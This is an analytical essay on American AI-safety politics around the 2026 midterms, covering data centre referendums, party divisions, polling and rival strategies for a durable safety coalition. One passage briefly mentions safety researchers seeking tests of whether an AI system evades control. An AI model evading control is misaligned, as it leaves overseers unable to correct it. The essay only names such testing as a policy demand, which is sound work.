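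Data centres are the exception. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, and almost half of those measures were in Ohio, which has voted for Trump three times. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. With results this lopsided, many Republicans must have voted against the industry, which matches polls showing that most people in both parties opposed a data centre in their own area. Like the freeze referendums, these measures let people vote on the issue itself rather than on a party or candidate.

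### From opinion gaps to votes

Politicians appear to be further apart on AI than their voters. *What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress*, by the consultancy Penta, scored the parties from −100 (most regulation) to +100 (least). In its figures for the 2026 midterms, Democrats averaged −31.1 and Republicans +34.1, and the two distributions hardly overlapped. Penta's scale can't be compared directly with a poll, but the average Republican politician leaned towards less regulation, while most Republican voters told Annenberg that the government had done too little to regulate AI.

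Low salience would explain how Republican politicians can differ so much from their voters. A member of Congress who ignores voters on an issue they care little about risks few votes, and can follow the president, donors or personal conviction. The risk is greater when an issue is concrete and local, as with data centres, or when a proposal would take power from the member's state. Republicans were willing to defy the industry in both cases. Consistent with this, Toscano and Stone's experiment found that supporting an override of state laws hurt Republican candidates in the states where Trump was strongest.

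The partisan gap in opinion carries over unevenly into votes. Some of the largest cross-party votes on AI have been to block something, such as a moratorium or a data centre. People can oppose the same proposal for different reasons, but to pass a law they have to agree on its contents. The rejection of the Great American AI Act fits this pattern, and the New York votes are the main counterexample.

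### Divisions inside each party

Republicans are divided between those who want AI companies left alone and those who distrust them. The first group includes Sacks and the investors behind Leading the Future, and the second includes Bannon, Hawley and many of the voters who rejected data centres. Governors are a third faction and may care most about their own authority. The first group had the president's support throughout 2025 and 2026 but lost nearly every open contest, including the Senate vote on the moratorium. Republicans who want stricter rules are unlikely to gain much in the new Congress, because they will be in the minority and several candidates backed by the safety groups lost their elections.

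Democrats agree that the government should do more about AI, but disagree about what it should do. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) describes several camps, which one party insider called "various tribes warring in the dark". Progressives around Sanders want moratoriums on data centres and protection for workers, possibly paid for by new taxes. Business-friendly Democrats prefer to have data centres compensate the places that host them. Others want to start with measures that most people already accept, such as disclosure rules and limits on addictive features for children. A fourth camp has adopted the safety movement's demands for independent audits and limits on chip exports.

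Affordability has been the more reliable message for Democrats so far, and it doesn't require voters to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. Abigail Spanberger won the Virginia governorship in 2025 partly by promising that data centres would pay their fair share for electricity, according to GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms*, and Hochul made a similar promise in New York.

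Trahan's alliance with a Republican weakened within months. In June they wrote a bill together, and her own party rejected it. By December she argued in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that voters had backed guardrails in the midterms and that Democrats couldn't wait until 2028 to deliver them. The same series included an essay by Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, titled *Republicans can help America win the AI race safely*. Her title emphasizes rules and his emphasizes winning, the same priorities that divide the parties' voters in polls.

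The new Congress may push the parties further apart. WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas on how the administration approved chip sales to China and on companies' donations to the White House ballroom. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) quotes Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Democratic speaker, promising to investigate "corrupt abuse of power" in the Commerce Department's dealings with Nvidia. Such inquiries may be justified, but if they dominate the news, Republicans could come to see concern about AI as an attack on their president. A Reuters/Ipsos poll suggests that voters have little confidence in Congress on AI (*Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously*, Political Wire, 2026).

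Even on Hashim's most optimistic count, 56 senators and 261 representatives, Democrats couldn't pass a law alone. They would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that usually end debate, and he expects those to be easy to find after such a defeat. He predicts a law stronger than the FRONTIER Act in early 2027, with mandatory testing of the most powerful models, and thinks Trump might sign it. If Trump vetoed it, supporters would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him, including 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives even if every Democrat voted yes.

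## Competing strategies for a lasting coalition on AI safety

If Congress passes an AI law in 2027, the president who takes office in January 2029 may not want it. Campaigners disagree about how to build a coalition across political groups that would survive a change of government or party leadership. Some want to keep AI safety nonpartisan, while others want Democrats to make it their issue. Some hope to unite people with different fears behind one demand, and others would rather rely on experts and officials than on a mass movement. No experiment has compared these strategies, so the evidence comes from polls, earlier campaigns and experiments on other subjects.

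### Keeping party labels off the issue

*AI safety can't afford a second cause*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical scientist who finds an asteroid with an even chance of hitting Earth within a decade. She warns Congress about it but also posts about zoning reform, and people begin to doubt the danger and see the asteroid as one more political cause. The essay accepts that AI safety is political, since licences and treaties are matters for governments. But it argues that campaigners should keep quiet about housing, immigration or the Middle East, because every unrelated opinion drives away people who disagree with it.

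Felix De Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US, which wants to halt development of the most powerful AI, draws a similar lesson from the polarisation of climate change. "We need to avoid this outcome at all costs," he says in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* *Preventing AI safety politicization*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests following the example of issues that largely escaped party politics, such as the ozone layer, aviation safety and nuclear arms control. It recommends appealing to shared values and, where possible, presenting AI as a technical problem.

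Even careful campaigners can't control their opponents. The LessWrong essay says that fossil fuel companies worked for decades to make climate change look like a left-wing cause, and that the proposed remedies resembled things the left already wanted. AI companies also have a lot to lose, and the usual proposed remedy is again regulation. *The current AI strategic landscape*, another forum post, warns that a split between left and right would mean "a lot of trouble" and describes it as almost inevitable. The LessWrong essay replies that agreement between parties is always unstable, so campaigners have to keep working at it by recruiting champions in both parties and giving each side its own reason to care.

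The Zika experiment supports this strategy, because a danger without political associations didn't divide people until a news story linked it to politics. The precedents are less encouraging than the forum post implies. Protecting the ozone layer meant replacing a few chemicals, while slowing AI would cost some of the world's most valuable companies a lot of money. Party politics also affected arms control, and every vote against President Obama's treaty with Russia came from a Republican. It is also late to prevent a split over AI, since Democrats were already 24 points more likely than Republicans to call its risks very serious in September 2026.

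### Letting Democrats own the issue

Some Democrats see that gap as an opportunity. Ten days after the midterms, Tomorrow Together, a group that had campaigned against AI companies' political power, announced $1.1 million of research into how to talk to voters about AI before the 2028 presidential election. Its co-founder Rob Flaherty says that voters didn't know whom to trust on AI at the start of the campaign, and that Democrats now lead thanks to President Trump (ABC News, *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda*, 2026). Veterans of the Obama and Biden administrations have set up the American Innovation Policy Forum to define a centre-left position on AI (Axios, *Obama-Biden alumni launch AI policy initiative*, 2026).

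Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, founded a nonprofit called Who Decides in September 2026, after losing a Democratic primary for Congress. Gioino (2026), in *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'*, reports that it had raised $10 million and hoped for another $20 million in 2027. It plans to work in 11 battleground states through organisations already active there. Bores says he will talk to anyone, but only Democrats had contacted him by then.

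The case for one party owning the issue is that a party works hardest on issues it expects to win votes with, and that it can write a stronger law if it doesn't have to bargain with its opponents. The risk is that the other party will repeal the law. In 2022 Democrats passed large tax credits for clean energy without a single Republican vote. In 2025 Republicans ended many of them early, in the same bill that had included a moratorium on state AI laws until senators removed it. Trump is also president until 2029, and one reader told Transformer that a purely left-wing movement won't move a right-wing administration.

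Some laws passed by one party last. The Affordable Care Act passed in 2010 without Republican votes but survived a repeal attempt in 2017, when millions of people depended on it for health insurance. A law requiring audits of AI companies would create no such group of beneficiaries, because nobody can point to a disaster that an audit prevented.

Defenders of a left-wing alliance reply that Republicans aren't offering anything comparable. One commenter on the LessWrong essay says that the left has long wanted to restrain AI, while the right's interest in beating China does more to fuel the arms race than to improve safety. Another answers that many people on the left consider AI a scam and so don't believe it will transform the world. This second commenter names Josh Hawley, Marsha Blackburn and Ron DeSantis as Republicans who take the danger seriously.

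Polls give Flaherty little support. Pew Research Center (2026) found in July that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party would handle AI better. At the conference where Tomorrow Together announced its project, the Democratic data analyst David Shor said that AI is a rare issue on which voters in both parties want regulation. If Republicans want it partly because neither party owns the issue yet, a Democratic campaign to own it could destroy that agreement. Experiments on party cues, in which people judged a policy by who proposed it, suggest this danger is serious.

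### Conflict as a way to get attention

Others accept polarisation because they think indifference is the bigger problem. In a poll of 1,502 registered voters conducted for Bores's group, both parties' voters wanted the public, rather than Silicon Valley billionaires, to decide AI's future, but they ranked AI last among 13 issues they cared about (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*).

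Togelius (2025) argues in *Making AI Political* that decisions affecting everyone belong in politics and that leaving the law unchanged is also a decision. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier complained in March 2026, in *AI Is Going to Emerge as a Key Issue Concerning Voters*, that few leaders were taking a strong stand on AI even though a political divide already existed. In *The Nation*, Bores recalls that Franklin Roosevelt welcomed the hatred of the rich in 1936. Bores calls the millions that the industry network Leading the Future spent against him "a credential".

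Bores's campaign is the best evidence for this view. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI, says in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores was polling in single digits before the Leading the Future network attacked him and finished within a few thousand votes of winning. But groups on his side also spent heavily, which probably explains some of his rise. Outside spending on the race passed $40 million, and Leading the Future's attacks made up about $7.6 million of that.

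Bores was also running against other Democrats, so his fight was with an industry rather than the other party. Axios reports that Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, won a race for the state Senate after months of public defiance over AI safety. Campaigners may be able to use conflict to draw attention without dividing voters by party. Climate change shows the drawback of partisan conflict, since Democrats' concern and Republicans' doubts have grown at the same time.

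### Joining people with different fears

Alex McCoy, who builds left-wing alliances for the advocacy group Humans First, thinks AI safety needs supporters who care about other issues. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, he says people will protest about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres, but not about extinction. He calls these concerns "symptoms" of a small group of billionaires gathering power without guardrails. John Sherman, the president of the AI Risk Network, worries most about extinction but thinks campaigners have to take "side roads" to reach that issue. He would start with parents and people who live near data centres.

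Protests about superintelligence alone have been small. One in San Francisco in March 2026 attracted between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that hardly any major AI safety organisation has tried to build a coalition, and that only a little over 1,000 people had committed to a planned march on Washington.

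In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht warns that such a movement would drift from its purpose. People who join because they dislike technology companies or fear for their jobs will want policies that address those concerns. Leaders with a complicated message about losing control of AI would struggle to hold these members' attention. Politicians could then satisfy the movement with a popular measure that does nothing to prevent catastrophe.

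McCoy replies that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that whichever organised groups turn up will shape the result. Transformer adds that extinction has little public support to lose as an issue, since it ranked last among concerns about AI in every demographic group in a 2025 poll. In experiments, messages about jobs and children appealed to people more than messages about extinction, and hearing about extinction didn't reduce concern about present harms. These results favour McCoy's position where the public is concerned, but they can't show which of these dangers a legislator would act on.

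The closest precedent is the RAISE Act, which was supported by 55 organisations with interests ranging from AI policy to chatbots in schools. Bores says its opponents, by contrast, always came from the same small part of Silicon Valley. Unions, consumer groups and a safety group all opposed the draft federal bill of June 2026, each for their own reasons. The same mixture of groups can help pass or defeat a bill, depending on its text.

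A narrow demand therefore has to give each group something it wants. Independent testing before release might suit several of them. Parents' groups could ask for tests of how chatbots treat children, national security officials for tests of help with weapons, and safety researchers for tests of whether a system evades control. Religious groups are harder to place because nobody has properly measured which AI policies a religious appeal would build support for. Unions would gain the least, since an AI system can pass every test and still replace their members. Jobs may therefore be the concern that a safety law addresses least, even though they may be the best subject for recruiting people.

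### Relying on experts and officials

Leicht thinks a mass movement would put at risk two assets AI safety already has, the credibility of its experts and the public's spontaneous support for regulation. One reason is that the right policy changes as the technology does. A movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, would now be campaigning for something unworkable, and its members would see any change of goal as a betrayal. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could see whether deaths were falling, but nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction.

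Leicht also worries about appearances. Politicians take 5,000 angry callers seriously because they assume many more voters feel the same way, but they won't if a foundation paid to recruit the callers. He believes the Senate removed the moratorium on state AI laws partly because the opposition was obviously genuine. Radical supporters can also embarrass moderate ones. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, parted with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He said he regretted the language.

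Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, would also go straight to officials but is impatient with the usual insiders. He based his plan for the campaign group ControlAI on the belief that most policymakers have never heard of superintelligence or the risk of extinction. If that's right, explaining the danger plainly will achieve more than years of trying to look respectable.

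Critics point out that work done behind the scenes can be undone the same way. Trump rescinded Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required AI companies to be more open about their systems, and the European Union delayed parts of its AI Act. But Britain's Conservative government set up the AI Security Institute at almost the same time as Biden's order, also with little public pressure, and Labour kept it after winning power in 2024. The institute had staff, a budget and technical work that ministers found useful, and neither party had campaigned against it.

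Working quietly is easiest while voters aren't paying attention, but that is changing in the United States, where both sides of the AI debate spent heavily on the midterms. Experts would also have trouble leading a public campaign, because Americans view AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists, and most Republicans would rather scientists stayed out of policy debates.

Radical campaigners can help moderate ones. Insulate Britain, which blocked roads to demand better-insulated homes, was unpopular and said it had failed. But Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, a British research group, credits it with raising the profile of home insulation so that moderate groups could win real policy changes. Leicht accepts that this can happen, but only if the public can tell radicals from moderates, and he doubts it can in the case of AI.

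He instead recommends a collection of narrow groups, each speaking for people with a particular interest in AI. His example is Encode, which combined youth advocacy with legislation against child sexual abuse material. He suggests similar groups for workers and artists. His plan is closer to McCoy's than their argument makes it seem, because both want unions and parents involved. They mainly disagree about whether those groups should belong to a movement that calls itself AI safety.

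### Two demands and whom they would lose

How large a coalition can be depends on what it asks for. About eight in ten adults call keeping AI under human control a high priority for the government, with little difference between the parties. A coalition built on that demand would lose supporters when it had to define control. Few people would object to requiring that developers be able to switch off their systems. If control meant government approval before each release, the first to leave would probably be the three in ten Republicans who think the government already regulates AI about the right amount.

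"Slow down, even if China gains" is much riskier. Labow reports how many people in each party think AI is developing too fast, and Pew Research Center asked in June how important it was for the United States to lead the world in AI. The natural supporters of this demand are people who think AI is moving too fast and don't consider leadership extremely or very important. No published poll gives their number, but the two sets of answers put limits on it:

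| Opinion | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% |
| US leadership is not extremely or very important | 66% | 46% |
| Both, lowest possible share | 42% | 0% |
| Both, if the answers are unrelated | 50% | 25% |
| Both, highest possible share | 66% | 46% |

The lowest possible share is the sum of the first two rows minus 100, or zero if that is negative, and the highest is the smaller of the two rows. If the answers are unrelated, the share is the product of the two rows, which for Republicans is 0.54 × 0.46, or about 25%. In that case, adding "even if China gains" would lose more than half of the Republicans who think AI is moving too fast and about a third of the Democrats who do. The true shares are probably somewhat higher than the table's middle estimate, since people who want AI to slow down presumably care less about winning. The polls also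 had different samples, and some people who value leadership might still accept a delay.

Poll wording could hide this problem from campaigners. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred careful development and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Majorities of every group chose caution. But Fox mentioned China only as a reason for speed, and people who chose caution didn't have to accept that another country might overtake theirs. Goddard reports that respondents were split when a Politico poll did mention falling behind.

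Making a slowdown conditional might win back some Republicans. The nuclear freeze campaign, which asked both superpowers to stop, won most of its referendums. Calling for the US to slow down if China does too would avoid the worst of the loss in Republican support, but it depends on a foreign government and is harder to fit into a slogan. Few people came to the San Francisco protest, which asked each AI company to commit to pausing if all the others did.

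### The price of each ally

Campaigners are tempted to focus on data centres because so many people already oppose them. Linking AI to electricity bills and noise should alienate few people on the right, where many voters have rejected local projects. But linking it to climate change would tie AI to the most partisan danger in American politics. Even electricity bills worry Democrats more than Republicans. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* reports that in early 2026, 29% of Democrats and 11% of Republicans expected AI to have a *very* negative effect on household utility costs. Public concern about AI's environmental impact has grown over the past year, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026), so the temptation to campaign on data centres will grow too.

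The alliance also has substantive drawbacks. A local ban on data centres may only move the computers to another state, and it doesn't affect how carefully a company tests its systems. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, told Transformer that the two sides can't even agree on how much water data centres use. An expert who repeats a bad statistic to please an ally loses credibility with officials.

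Linking AI safety to competition with China has roughly the opposite effect. It appeals to Republicans and national security officials, and it supports measures such as limits on chip exports. But people who fear AI because China might develop it first have good reason to oppose any slowdown. The link would also put off Democrats, who are less likely to care about leading in AI. One commenter on the LessWrong essay expects AI to divide nationalists from internationalists instead of left from right. If so, appealing to competition with China would deepen the main political divide over AI.

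Children's safety is the easiest issue to build a coalition around, because majorities of both parties are worried about it. But it is also the easiest concern to address without reducing extinction risk, for example with age checks on chatbots. Campaigners could give each audience its own reason to care, as the LessWrong essay recommends, provided the reasons support the same demand. For example, fear of China and fear for children can both support mandatory testing, but fear of China can't support a unilateral pause.

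### What would make a coalition last

Some policies need less continuing political support than others. An executive order lasts only as long as presidents want it to. A law stays in force until Congress repeals it, though a hostile government can neglect to enforce it. Liability depends less on who governs, because injured people can sue whichever party is in office. Proposing to make AI companies liable for harm to children also helped candidates of both parties in Toscano and Stone's experiment. But courts act after the damage is done, which would be too late to prevent extinction. Liability could still make companies more cautious in general, and annual audits, like those Illinois will require, could cover dangers that have not yet hurt anyone.

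When both parties help enact a law, both have a reason to defend it, and this shared ownership probably helped Republican presidents get arms treaties through the Senate. An AI law that a Democratic Congress passed and Trump signed would have a similar advantage, since Republicans couldn't easily dismiss it as a Democratic project. But party leaders change, and shared ownership did not stop Trump from leaving the INF Treaty, which Reagan had signed.

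Repeated events can renew interest that would otherwise fade. Maddie Kriger of Tomorrow Together told ABC News that more and worse AI incidents were possible in the next year and that her group wanted to be ready. Britain's campaign against the slave trade took two decades to win the ban of 1807 and about three more to abolish slavery, which is too long for a cause to rely on its initial enthusiasm.

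Gun control shows the risk of relying on events. Shootings recur and close to 90% of Americans in both parties support background checks, but Gioino notes that Congress rarely acts. People usually blame this on lobbyists outspending an unorganised majority. Events can also draw more attention from one party than the other. Bores said that 16 members of Congress, all Democrats, contacted him in the week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. An AI accident could divide the public as Covid-19 did if the first response people heard about was one party's bill.
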